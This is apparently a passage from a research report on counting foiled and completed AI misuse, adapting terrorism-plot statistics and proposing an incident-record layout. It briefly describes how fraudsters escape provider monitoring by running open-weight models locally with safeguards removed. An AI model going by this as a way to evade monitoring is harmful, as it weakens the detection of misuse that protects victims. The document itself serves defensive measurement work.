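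START found something similar in the United States. Lone wolves, whom it defines as people without outside guidance or contact with fellow conspirators, were behind 14 per cent of its 121 jihadist plots. When it included possible lone wolves, 63.2 per cent of the plots had some success, which fits 12 plots out of 19. If those are the right counts, this wider group was behind about a sixth of all the plots but nearly half of the 25 that had any success.

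Foiled plots and attacks also differ in who takes part. Nesser's institute recorded 39 attacks by followers of Islamic State in Europe between 2014 and 2017, and six of them (15 per cent) involved at least one foreign fighter, someone who had joined a conflict abroad. When foiled plots are included, the count is 20 out of 81, so foreign fighters were involved in 14 of the 42 foiled plots, or a third. Someone who studied only attacks would therefore underestimate the part foreign fighters played, while studying only foiled plots would lead to an overestimate.

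Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2016) used a database of extremist crimes to compare jihadist homicides in the United States between 1990 and 2014 with unsuccessful plots. They found that the unsuccessful plotters and their intended crimes differed in several important ways from the killers and their crimes. A profile of arrested plotters is therefore a poor guide to those the police miss, and a profile of banned users is presumably a poor guide to the people who misuse AI without being caught.

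These differences can change the results of research on what causes terrorism. In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023) examined how closely plots and attacks correlate and analysed jihadism in Europe. They found that common research designs for predicting terrorism can give different results depending on whether the researcher counts plots or attacks. Adding a measure of how capable each state's security services are, to account for good policing, did not solve the problem.

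The figures for lone attackers suggest one reason. A measure of capability gives a country one value, but the same police force stops a much larger share of group plots than of lone ones. If a country has 100 plots a year, half of them by lone attackers, about 42 become attacks by Nesser's percentages. If the lone share rises to 80 per cent, about 51 do, an increase of more than a fifth with the same number of plots and the same police. Capability also responds to the threat, since governments usually give their security services more money after an attack, so it is hard to separate cause from effect.

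### When police look harder at some people

In the model, the extra attention that American agencies gave jihadists after September 2001 raises *f* for jihadist plots, because police who look harder stop more plots. It may also inflate *N*. An agent who watches a group closely will hear talk that would have led to nothing, and if an arrest follows, a dataset may record that talk as a plot. Byman and McCabe think the bias is greatest for plots that police detect early and that might never have become attacks.

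Neglect has the opposite effect. They point out that for much of American history nobody recorded white supremacist violence as terrorism. The attacks were conspicuous, but people put them in another category. A bank does the same when it records a fraud without asking whether the voice on the phone was synthetic.

Police can also become good at catching one type of plotter. CTC Sentinel (2025), the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, published a study of 44 minors who had planned jihadist attacks in Europe since 2022, and referred to a "current high rate of foiled plots". That rate may well reflect good police work, but the new generation of suspects are teenagers who radicalise mainly online, and those who post their intentions may also be easier to find than the disciplined networks of the past.

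Plots that nobody stops and that never become attacks leave almost no trace. START had enough information to determine when the authorities discovered 114 of its American plots. They discovered only three after the fact, for example by arresting someone for another reason. Those three suggest that there were others, but they don't show how many.

### Successful AI misuse is hard to recognise

Terrorists want people to notice their attacks, and some claim responsibility, while fraudsters want victims to believe nothing unusual has happened and spies want to stay inside the network. So *a* is close to 1 for terrorism and often close to zero for AI misuse. Figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected on investment scams in 2025 give a rough idea of how low it can be, with 21 entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) against about 4,400 complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI. One entry can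 stand for many victims, but most victims never complain, so the model's 0.05 may be too high.

A company that investigates a break-in may recover the malicious software and the commands the intruder typed, but these seldom show whether a person or a model wrote them. The public learned of AI's part in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 from Anthropic, which had the group's conversations with its model. Even the campaign's successful intrusions are recorded as AI misuse because Anthropic caught the group.

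Many of the known successes also come from the interceptor, so they can't serve as an independent check on the foiled cases. If the spies had used a model that nobody monitored, the break-ins might still have been discovered, but as ordinary hacking.

Some AI misuse is easy to recognise, such as a faked video of a politician that spreads in public while people argue over whether it is real. Suppose defenders foil a fifth of AI deepfake plots and a fifth of AI fraud plots, and publish half of the cases they foil. Suppose also that somebody links half of the completed deepfakes to AI, but only one in 20 of the completed frauds. The record would then show 20 per cent of deepfake plots foiled, which is correct, and 71 per cent of fraud plots, when the true figure is also 20. A reader might conclude that banks and AI companies were stopping most AI fraud and should turn to deepfakes.

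### Six stages on the way to a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six stages that an incident must pass through before it appears in a public database. The table adapts these stages to misuse and applies them, with invented probabilities, to two versions of the fraud against the retired teacher. In one she pays, and in the other the voice-cloning company stops the man before he can call her.

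| Stage | What has to happen | She pays | The company stops him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody finds out | 0.9 | 1 |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises AI's part in it | 0.2 | 1 |
| Recording | A record survives | 0.8 | 1 |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Within scope | The case fits the database's definitions | 1 | 0.2 |
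| **Chance of an entry** | All six | **0.7%** | **1%** |

No stage in the first case is very unlikely on its own, but the probabilities multiply, so fewer than one fraud in 100 is recorded. If telephone companies began to label synthetic voices and the probability of attribution rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the number of recorded frauds would double even if the actual number stayed the same.

The two endings have similar chances of being recorded only because of the last stage. The AIID normally leaves out cases in which a built-in safeguard worked, so the table gives the stopped plot a low chance at that stage. A database that accepted every foiled plot would have a 5 per cent chance of recording the stopped plot, about seven times the chance for the completed fraud. The ratio *r*/*a* therefore depends on a database's rules as well as on what happens in the world. Including foiled misuse gives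 more information but makes the apparent share of foiled cases less reliable.

Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims much more often than slow harm to people whom journalists rarely cover. They put terrorism-related incidents in a middle group, because governments sometimes keep them secret for national security reasons. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclosed about them, notes that databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking AI firms. A fraud carried out with ChatGPT is more newsworthy than one carried out with a little-known tool.

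### Models that run on the user's own computer

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it without an account. If the fraudster runs one on his own computer, no company sees his request for a script, so no company can block it, ban him or mention him in a report. The developer may have trained the model to refuse such requests, but users can remove these safeguards, and the open models that Tech Against Terrorism tested without them rarely refused.

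In the model, suppose that AI companies do all the foiling and that all 100 plots start on services they monitor. The record contains 14 cases. Now half of the plotters move to models on their own computers, so the companies could truthfully report that misuse of their services had halved. They foil 10 of the remaining 50 plots, and the public hears of five. Ninety plots succeed, and four or five of those enter the record. The number of recorded cases falls by about a third, from 14 to nine or ten, while the number of successful plots rises from 80 to 90.

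Other defenders can still stop an attempt. A clerk can block the teacher's payment whichever model wrote the script, and a mail filter can catch a phishing message from any source, but their records seldom show whether AI was involved. Police who search a suspect's computer may find the model and some of the conversations. This is probably the best evidence available on this sort of misuse, but it covers only people who have already attracted attention for something else.

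Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which could keep logs and close accounts just as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Misuse can go unseen when people run a model locally or when the host chooses not to monitor its users. Comparing developers by the number of misuse cases linked to them is therefore unfair to those that monitor their users. A developer with no published cases may have harmless users, or it may be unable to see what they do.

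If skilled criminals switch to local models first, the average skill of those left on monitored services will fall, and a company could mistake this for a decline in skill among criminals generally.

### Estimating plots in progress

Edward Kaplan, who studies operations research at Yale, estimated how many jihadist plots were under way in the United States at any moment. His method uses the fact that the average number of plots in progress equals the rate at which plots begin multiplied by how long they last. Similarly, if three customers enter a shop every hour and each stays 20 minutes, the shop contains one customer on average.

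Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, found 26 cases linked to plans to attack Americans among 1,054 federal terrorism prosecutions, and added nine from another study. Seven of the 35 plots ended in an attack or an attempt and 28 in arrests. Court documents seldom include a plot's exact start date, so Kaplan assigned each an earliest and a latest plausible date. For one conspiracy that began in a California prison, the earliest is 1 December 2004, when one man told another to recruit helpers and acquire guns. The latest is 19 May 2005, when a third man began researching a target online.

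He could date 30 of the plots, which lasted an estimated 270 days on average, or 0.74 years. Thirty plots in 9.8 years is 3.06 a year, and multiplying by 0.74 gives 2.26 plots in progress at any time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.42 to 3.6. Including the five undated plots, assuming the same average length, raises the estimate to 2.64.

This is an ingenious way to learn about open cases from closed ones, but it misses plots that nobody ever discovers. Kaplan excludes plots that fizzle out on their own and bases the starting rate on plots that became public. Investigators may also already know about a plot that counts as "in progress". The 30 plots include the Newburgh and Portland stings, in which FBI operatives were helping the plotters, so part of the duration is time that investigators chose to let pass.

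Kaplan's earlier *Terror Queues*, published in 2010, tries to estimate the number of undetected plots directly. It treats plots as customers and undercover agents or informants as servers who have to find them. An agent busy with one plot cannot detect another. The same must be true at an AI company. If its investigators spend two months on one espionage group, its count of other cases may fall because nobody was looking. But such a model needs an estimate of how fast a free agent finds a plot, and the plots that agents found are a biased sample for estimating that.

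For AI misuse, Little's law is most useful for measuring how quickly a company catches operations. Suppose a company bans 500 fraud operations a year, each after it has run for 73 days (0.2 years). On any given day, about 100 operations that the company will eventually catch are active (500 × 0.2). If the company halves the delay, that number falls to 50, although the number of bans stays the same. Companies could calculate the average delay from their own logs, and it would be a better measure of their defences than the total number of banned accounts. It would still leave out the operations they never catch.

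### Estimating from overlapping lists

Another method estimates the total number of cases by comparing two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many fish in the next catch have marks. If a fifth do, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake. For two lists with *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases, of which *m* appear on both, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

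Suppose a country has 500 AI-assisted fraud operations, of which AI companies have found 100 and the police 60. If the two worked independently, about 12 operations would be on both lists. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap, 100 × 60 / 12, gives the correct total of 500. The lists together contain only 148 operations, so the estimate includes another 352 that nobody found.

The estimate assumes that the companies and the police find cases independently. If the companies report cases to the police, the overlap grows. With 30 shared cases the estimate falls to 200, because referrals make the lists look nearly complete. If the companies see only users of their own services and the police mostly catch people with local models, the overlap might shrink to three and the estimate would rise to 2,000. The true number is 500 in all three examples, and the analyst could not tell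 from the two lists which estimate to believe.

When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AIID had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. Both depend mainly on news articles, and probably on many of the same ones, so their overlap would at best help to estimate how many incidents journalists had covered. A fraud that no newspaper mentioned has almost no chance of appearing on either list.

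Using more lists helps, but it requires choices that can change the estimate. The British government published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery while preparing the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Silverman, who had produced that estimate from six lists, re-examined it in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019). He found that a small proportion of the possible statistical models gave rather different estimates, and that other reasonable ways of choosing a model might select one of those. The choice that mattered most was how to represent the links between lists. He also developed a new method that gave stable results on the data he tried.

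Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the technique on runs where the true count was known. Programs replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while a separate ledger counted every action. Theodoro then shut down the components that carried two of the logs, so both lost records at the same time. When the estimate also used a record of the system's final state, its 95 per cent interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, compared with 10 when it used only the two logs that failed together. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of data problems.

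The incident databases have much the same problem as those two logs, since both miss cases the press does not report. They need a different kind of source, such as a survey that asks people whether they have lost money to fraud.

The method can also fail without warning. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no mark on the system's final state. The interval should have contained the true count about 95 per cent of the time but did so only 19 per cent of the time, and it was hardly any wider than before. In another simulation, matching records by description instead of by an exact identifier reduced how often the interval contained the true count from 95 to 40 per cent. Provider threat reports rarely name the people behind an operation, so anyone matching these reports with police files would have to rely on descriptions.

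Estimates of the number of cases also leave open how serious the unseen ones are. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) covers deadly incidents that several reporting systems recorded only in part. For each period or region, it sets out to estimate both the number of missing incidents and the deaths in them. An estimate for AI fraud would also need to treat the number of missing cases and their losses separately, because a multimillion-dollar theft from a company is more likely to be recorded than a $300 loss. Multiplying the number of missing cases by the average recorded loss would probably exaggerate the harm.

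### Ranges instead of single figures

An analyst who cannot justify a single estimate can still calculate bounds on the true figure. The economist Charles Manski developed such bounds for data with selection problems, and Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, mention them among the methods for testing their model of AI failures on incident databases.

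In the opening example, the record contains 10 foiled and four completed plots. Suppose the analyst knows only that the public hears of between 30 and 80 per cent of foiled plots, and that somebody links between 2 and 20 per cent of completed ones to AI. Dividing the recorded counts by these percentages gives between 12.5 and 33 foiled plots and between 20 and 200 completed ones. The real share foiled is then between 6 and 63 per cent.

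That range is wide, but it excludes the 71 per cent that the raw record suggests. If companies opened their files and narrowed the first probability to between 45 and 55 per cent, the range would become 8 to 53 per cent. If a survey of victims instead narrowed the second to between 4 and 6 per cent, the range would become 11 to 33 per cent. In this example, research on successful frauds would tell us more about how many frauds were foiled than further research on the foiled ones.

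The range is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Without any assumptions, the analyst can say that there were at least 14 plots, of which at least 10 were foiled and at least four completed. Mengesha and colleagues use databases this way, as a lower bound on the true amount of harm. They also recommend giving no estimate when an expert's plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

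Even modest uncertainty can weaken a conclusion. In a study of chatbots and self-harm, researchers allowed for their estimates of harm to be wrong by a factor of two and their estimates of exposure by a factor of 1.5. This left a 58.6 per cent chance that conversations had become safer while more people had them, a 31.6 per cent chance that the data supported no conclusion, and a 9.8 per cent chance that the harm per conversation was getting worse. Misuse was harder to assess. The researchers classified both deepfake scams and cyberattacks as unanswerable, in the case of cyberattacks because attackers don't announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported.

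### Comparing years

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out. If somebody links the same share of completed frauds to AI every year, whether 1, 5 or 30 per cent, a rise from 40 recorded frauds to 60 means that frauds rose by half.

If each kind of plot keeps the same probability of being recorded, trends in the recorded counts of completed and foiled plots are reliable separately, but not when the two are added together. In the opening example, those probabilities (*r* and *a*) stayed the same and the total still rose from 14 to 23, only because defenders foiled more plots. Anyone who wants a trend from a mixed record should therefore count the outcomes separately. The ratio of foiled to completed plots is also useful. It rose from 10:4 to 20:3 in the record and from 20:80 to 40:60 in reality, a 2.7-fold increase in both cases.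 An analyst could learn the size of that increase without knowing either probability, but not whether defenders had started by foiling 2 per cent of plots or 20. With only three or four completed cases recorded a year, chance could easily produce a change of that size.

Detection of AI misuse has not been stable, however. Companies have built investigation teams and published more, and Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise in its risk scores. More capable models may help both criminals and the people looking for them. The move to local models, if it is happening, makes misuse harder to detect.

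A company could measure part of the effect of better detection on its case counts by running this year's detection methods on a sample of last year's logs. If the old methods had found 100 operations in the sample and the new ones find 150, a 50 per cent rise in recorded operations between the two years could be entirely due to better detection. The company would have to keep the logs long enough, which may conflict with its promises to delete users' conversations. Operations that neither set of methods catches would still be missing from both figures.

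The date an entry carries also matters. Provider threat reports tend to group cases by when the company acted, so a new detection tool can produce a sudden cluster of operations that began at different times over two years. Grouping cases by when the misuse started avoids this, but makes recent periods look quiet because investigators haven't yet found everything that began in them. Kaplan's count of active plots, for example, falls to zero at the end of June 2011 because plots still in progress on that date were not in the data. He calculated the decline that this cut-off alone would produce, and it matched the decline he saw. Because plots lasted 270 days on average, his counts were too low for about the last two years of the data.

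## A record layout for unfinished misuse, tested on hard cases

To correct a count for detection bias, users need to know how each case ended and how it was discovered. Many incident records lack one or both. Before maintainers can add this information, they have to decide whether to leave unfinished cases out, keep them in a separate register, or include them with fields that users can filter by.

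### Three ways to handle an unfinished case

START leaves plots out of the Global Terrorism Database (GTD). The best argument for this is reliability, because coders have to establish only that the attackers set out. Even then, if police catch gunmen on their way, START counts an unsuccessful assault only when there is information that an assault was imminent. Much early AI misuse would also fail START's requirement of an independent source, because the only source is the company that caught the user. The main weakness of excluding plots is that it removes most cases in which a defence worked early, so the data cannot show whether such defences are improving.

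A separate register keeps unfinished cases out of the count of completed harms, and it can have its own threshold and standard of evidence. The AI Incident Database (AIID) treats its issues similarly. But cases can change status. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi looked foiled when ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but it had gone ahead by the end of the month. Someone has to notice such a change and move the entry, and a case can easily end up in both lists or in neither.

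The GTD's "doubt terrorism proper" field is a working model of the third option. When there is a strong possibility, but not certainty, that an event was terrorism, START includes it and marks the doubt. The coder then picks the most likely alternative from five: insurgency, another type of crime, conflict between or within groups, lack of intent, or an act by a state. A researcher with a strict definition can drop all the doubtful cases, and one who studies insurgency can keep those marked as possible insurgency. The two can then see which events they disagree about.

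The main weakness is that a filter helps only people who use it, and journalists and politicians usually quote the total. Filters can also distort trends when records are coded inconsistently over time. START has routinely recorded doubt only for events after 1997, and the state option only for events after 2012. It reviewed the older cases, but many lacked enough information to classify. A user who removes the doubtful cases from the whole series will therefore remove more from recent decades, which makes terrorism appear to have grown less than it did.

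The GTD filter marks uncertainty about whether an act was terrorism, whereas a database of foiled AI misuse mostly needs to mark uncertainty about whether anyone meant to cause harm. If the filter is changed to do that, the third option seems the best default for cases with a plan and a target. Tests and demonstrations belong in a separate register because nobody involved intends harm. A refused request with no sign of a plan should be counted only in company totals.

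### Eight fields from existing schemes

The layout below combines schemes that other people designed for other purposes, and no database uses it. START built its database of premeditated violence in the United States (T2V) in a similar way. The first version of the T2V codebook lists the source scheme for each of its 62 fields, so users can look up how a field worked elsewhere. Of those fields, 41 come from the GTD.

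| Field | Values | Adapted from |
|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | Pursuit, possession, launched, completed | START's ladder for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots (POICN) |
| Outcome | Successful, failed, foiled, disrupted; each yes, partly, no or unknown | START's variables for jihadist plots, plus the AI companies' "disrupted" |
| Stopping agent | AI system, AI company, target, third party, police, perpetrator; any number | Dahl's study of thwarted plots, with agents specific to AI |
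| AI's contribution | None, saved time or labour, a step depended on it, unknown | The AIID's but-for test, graded as in Anthropic's risk score |
| Strength of evidence | Grades 1 to 3 | Nesser's grades for jihadist plots |
| How the case became known | Target or third party, police or court, AI company, journalist, researchers' test | The Agent Incident Registry |
| Unit | One entry per campaign, with the numbers of accounts, targets and victims | The AIID's campaign rule and the GTD's links between related attacks |
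| Doubt | None, or the likeliest alternative: test, curiosity or fiction, venting, accident | The GTD's doubt filter |

The outcome field has four parts because a single field loses information. T2V has one field, coded as foiled (0), failed (1) or successful (2). START classed it as ordinal, so a bomber who changes his mind at home (failed) would rank above one whom the police stop at the target's door (foiled). T2V also has a code for an unknown date or age but none for an unknown outcome. A coder who doesn't know how a plot ended has to guess, and for AI misuse that would be most of the time.

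The but-for test applies here only to the stage the perpetrator reached. Each value should also have a certainty label. Goals, Methods, and Failures, a taxonomy that researchers have applied to AIID entries, separates what annotators know from what they think is potentially true. According to Paeth and colleagues, it also stores the relevant source passage and the annotator's reasons, so a later editor can raise or lower the confidence without starting again.

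### Five cases

In the table's refused-request case, the man asks a chatbot for a script to defraud a named retired teacher, and the chatbot company's log is the only source. In the second case, he reaches her with a cloned voice and a bank clerk blocks the payment. The Florida column covers only the alleged plan to kill. An asterisk marks a cell that another coder could reasonably fill in differently.

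| Field | Refused request | Payment blocked by bank | Florida arrest | GTG-1002 | GAO exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | Pursuit | Launched* | Pursuit* | Completed | Not applicable |
| Outcome | Unknown* | Foiled | Foiled* | Partly successful, disrupted | Not applicable |
| Stopping agent | AI system | Third party | Police, AI company* | AI company* | Not applicable |
| AI's contribution | None | A step depended on it* | Unknown | Saved labour* | Not applicable |
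| Strength of evidence | 3* | 2 | 2* | 2* | Not applicable |
| Became known through | AI company | Target and third party | AI company, then court | AI company | Researchers' test |
| Unit | 1 campaign, 1 target | 1 campaign, 1 target | 1 campaign, linked to a stalking entry* | 1 campaign, about 30 targets, up to 4 victims | 4 tests |
| Doubt | Curiosity or fiction* | None | Venting* | None | Test* |

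A coder could enter "foiled" as the outcome of the refused request if the log showed that the man gave up, but logs rarely show that. Only the target is well documented, a case Nesser's rules do not cover, so the evidence gets a 3, the lowest grade, as the cautious choice. The doubt entry is debatable, since the use of a real teacher's name makes it less likely that the man was writing a novel.

The blocked payment is better coded as "launched" if the act the fraudster planned was taking the money, which still required the teacher to pay. Someone could code it as "completed" because he had done everything he planned to do and was only waiting for the money. The entry for AI's contribution is correct only if someone has established that the voice was synthetic. If the teacher and the clerk only suspect it, the entry should be "unknown". The evidence is rated 2 because neither of them knows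 who the caller was.

The stage and evidence grade in the Florida case both depend on whether the man owned guns, which is disputed. If he did, the stage becomes possession and the evidence grade becomes 1. The outcome "foiled" is also disputable, because he may already have given up. The woman's screenshots probably helped the police, so a coder could add her as a stopping agent. A coder could also treat the stalking and the alleged plan as one campaign against one woman, but then a partly successful crime and an unproven plan would have the same outcome. A coder who agrees with the deputy that the messages showed planning would leave the doubt field empty.

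In GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign, Anthropic's bans may not be why some targets escaped, so a strict coder would enter "unknown" as the stopping agent for those targets. "Saved labour" is based on the company's estimate that the operation would otherwise have needed about ten people. Someone who thinks the group could not have found ten such people would say that the operation depended on AI. The evidence could be graded 3, because Anthropic is the only public source and names no victims.

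The GAO investigators were certainly running a test, so their exercise belongs in the register of tests. The asterisk is there because a company that saw only the conversations would have had reason to code them as plotters seeking a weapon.

The next table shows which cases would count under each of three existing rules. It applies only the rules' thresholds and ignores their exclusions of certain types of crime, such as T2V's exclusion of violence between intimate partners.

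| Case | Attack-only rule (GTD) | Plot dataset (T2V) | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request | No | No* | No |
| Payment blocked by bank | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a near harm |
| Florida arrest | No | Yes* | No* |
| GTG-1002 | Yes* | Yes | Yes |
| GAO exercise | No | No | No, at most an issue* |

The refused request has a target, as T2V requires, and a coder who likens a script to a manifesto might accept the request as the preparatory step. The "no" rests on the assumption that a step has to produce something. In the Florida case, the man's list of places the woman often went looks like the result of watching a target, which T2V accepts as a step, but he may have known her habits from their relationship.

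The AIID would leave out the Florida plan because nobody has shown that ChatGPT contributed to it. That could change if ChatGPT's replies became public and showed that it had encouraged the man behind the plan. GTG-1002 passes the attack-only rule, but START's rule about separate places could split it into about thirty entries. Atherton and McGregor presumptively exclude security demonstrations that cause no harm outside the test, but an editor might still record the GAO's findings as an issue.

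A real counterpart to the blocked payment is Incident 564, "Voice deepfake targets bank in failed transfer scam", which the AI Incident Database lists on its *Clive Kabatznik* page with Bank of America as the harmed party. The word "failed" could mean that the scammers made a mistake or that someone at the bank stopped them. The outcome and stopping-agent fields would record which it was.

### Do coders agree?

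Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents and the two main taxonomies that researchers had applied to them. The designers of one, CSET's harm taxonomy, repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures, partly to reduce differences between annotators. The differences shrank but did not disappear, in part because annotators brought their own cultural and personal experience. Paeth and colleagues report no agreement score, so the size of the remaining differences is unclear. They also suggest that it may be impossible to determine whether AI caused a harm, so the contribution field will probably be among the least consistent in any layout.

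Software also classifies the same event inconsistently. In 2024 scammers cloned the voice of the Indian billionaire Sunil Bharti Mittal to get money from one of his executives, who saw through the trick before any money moved. *AI Voice Cloning Scam Targets Bharti Executive* (OECD, 2024) includes the OECD monitor's explanation for each news article. One explanation classifies the event as a hazard because no harm materialised, while another classifies it as an incident because attempted harm is enough. The two explanations applied different definitions to the same facts.

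START removed two fields from the GTD, one on conflicts with several parties and one on whether a claim of responsibility was confirmed, because the definitions were unclear and coders applied them inconsistently. Maintainers who adopt eight new fields will probably have to drop one or two. They could identify the unreliable fields by having two people code the same sample and publishing the level of agreement for each field.

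Even perfect agreement would not solve the problem of missing cases. Behlendorf, Belur and Kumar (*Peering through the Kaleidoscope*, 2016) compared three databases built from media reports with police records of attacks by Maoist insurgents in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh from 2005 to 2009. They applied the GTD's definition to all four sources, so differing definitions could not explain differences between the sources. Trained coders then matched the attacks one by one, and one of the researchers checked each match.

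| Source | Attacks that fit the definition | Share of the 806 police-recorded attacks that it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Police records | 806 | 100% |
| Worldwide Incidents Tracking System (US government) | 296 | 32% |
| South Asia Terrorism Portal | 197 | 22% |
| Global Terrorism Database | 24 | 2% |

Even together, the three databases contained only 36 per cent of the attacks in the police records. The American government's system had 52 per cent of the fatal attacks but 19 per cent of the others. The police files also lacked between 9 and 13 per cent of the attacks in each media-based database.

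The study covers attacks in one insurgency, not foiled plots. But if journalists overlook most attacks that kill nobody, they probably also overlook most frauds that a bank clerk stops. Police records were the only way to discover how much the newspapers had missed, and banks' fraud files could similarly show how much AI misuse the press misses.

Allison (2021), in *The Devil's in the Details—or Is He?*, reported a different kind of error in the data behind CSIS's *The Escalating Terrorism Problem in the United States*. Of the 893 incidents, he reported 43 with the wrong ideology, and he listed another 19 that CSIS should have included. His breakdown of the miscoded cases adds up to 50, so his count seems to contain an error or some overlap. By either total, only about one incident in 20 was miscoded.

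The reasons for the errors are more useful than the rate. CSIS had borrowed entries from other datasets, often without checking them, and its coders inferred an ideology from the target when the attacker was unknown. Eric Frein, who killed a Pennsylvania state trooper in 2014, had written to his parents about the need for another revolution. CSIS coded him as left-wing, while New America, another think tank, coded him as right-wing. Allison would have entered "unclear". Nobody has checked the outcome codes in the same way as the ideology codes, but a coder who is reluctant to write "unknown" for a killer's politics will probably be just as reluctant to write it for how a plot ended.

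The next dispute concerned which cases to include. CSIS reported in September 2025 that left-wing plots and attacks were up 400 per cent on the previous year. Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) objects that this figure rested on five events, including the case of the woman who surrendered on the National Mall. Without her case, the rise would have been 300 per cent.

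The article accepts that there is a case for including her, but questions why CSIS left out a 17-year-old, active in neo-Nazi circles online, who allegedly killed his mother and stepfather as part of a plot to assassinate Donald Trump. It also cites T2V's count of 154 terrorist plots and attacks in the first half of 2025. One author used to work on T2V, so the comparison is not neutral, and T2V's rules are broader than CSIS's. Even so, CSIS counted only one right-wing incident and five left-wing ones over roughly the same months. In their reply, Byman and McCabe recommended systematic reviews of contested cases.

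### When the trial changes the story

Early accounts of a foiled plot are often wrong, and a database that never rechecks them keeps the mistakes. In 2016 a woman caused an explosion in the toilets of a Target shop while mixing chemicals to get high. People at first thought it was an attack over the company's policy on transgender customers. The real cause came out within months, but years later Allison found the explosion still listed as right-wing extremism in the CSIS data.

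New evidence can also rule out a case that looked sound. In July 2005 Maoists in Andhra Pradesh abducted two employees of a transport company, and the South Asia Terrorism Portal recorded the event. The police files showed that the kidnappers wanted only a ransom, so Behlendorf and colleagues dropped the case from their comparison.

START reduces such errors by collecting data some time after the events, when reports are more settled, and by giving priority to later sources. Each event keeps its identification number even if START corrects the date. The AIID instead records cases early and adjusts the wording. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to write "allegedly" while a lawsuit is pending and to state a violation directly once a court or regulator has found one. Editors keep "allegedly" after a settlement without an admission. They add a later ruling to the existing entry instead of creating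 a new incident.

T2V has fields for federal and state charges but none for verdicts, so a user cannot tell whether a jury later acquitted the plotter. For unfinished misuse, where the charge may be the best evidence that there was a plot at all, the record needs both. A workable set of revision rules would be:

- Review each entry at fixed points: when prosecutors bring charges, after a verdict or plea, and a year after a ban.
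- Change only the fields that the new evidence concerns, and keep the old value with its date.
- If a case turns out not to be misuse, mark it as withdrawn and give the reason, but do not delete it.
- Publish dated editions, so that anyone can reproduce an old figure.

A coder should not automatically withdraw an entry after an acquittal. If jurors thought there was no plot, withdrawal would be justified. If they thought the defendant had no part in it, the coder should correct the perpetrator, and if they thought an informant had entrapped him, the coder should note that an informant helped to build the plot. If the jurors' reason is unknown, the coder should keep the entry and lower its evidence grade. A conviction can also leave doubt. The Florida man's guilty plea confirms the stalking entry but is little evidence of whether he would have killed anyone, so the doubt mark on the alleged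 plan should stay.

Dated editions matter because rules change too. CSIS labels its current dataset with its release date and warns that users may be unable to replicate figures from its earlier analyses. START's first T2V codebook, from November 2025, covered acts dangerous to human life. Its second, from October 2026, also covers acts that threaten critical infrastructure. When maintainers widen a rule like this, they should either recode the old cases or mark a break in the series, because otherwise readers can mistake the effect of the new rule for a change in the threat.

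### Two series before any total

Maintainers should publish completed and unfinished misuse as separate series, because readers cannot recover the two counts from a total. A total is optional, since readers can add the counts themselves, and it should appear only after both series.

Revision affects the completed and unfinished series differently. Suppose the first edition for some year has 40 completed cases and 60 unfinished ones. Over the next two years, trials and reviews lead the maintainers to withdraw 15 of the unfinished cases, while police discover ten completed frauds that nobody had linked to AI. The completed series rises by a quarter, to 50, and the unfinished series falls by a quarter, to 45. The total drops only from 100 to 95, which a reader might mistake for a minor correction.

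The dates do not match either. START dates an attack in T2V by the day it took place and a foiled plot by the first arrest. If police make an arrest in December over an attack planned for the following spring, the plot counts in the earlier year. AI companies may catch a fraudster months before he would have phoned a victim, or long after he began. Adding the two series would therefore combine events from different stages of their plots.

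The unfinished series should have subtotals for launched and unlaunched cases, and should show a total without the doubtful cases beside the full total. Putting both totals in the headline table partly makes up for most people never using a filter. Of the five cases above, GTG-1002 would go into the completed series and the blocked payment into the unfinished series as a launched case. The refused request and the Florida plan would count as unlaunched cases, but only in the full total. The GAO exercise would appear in neither series.
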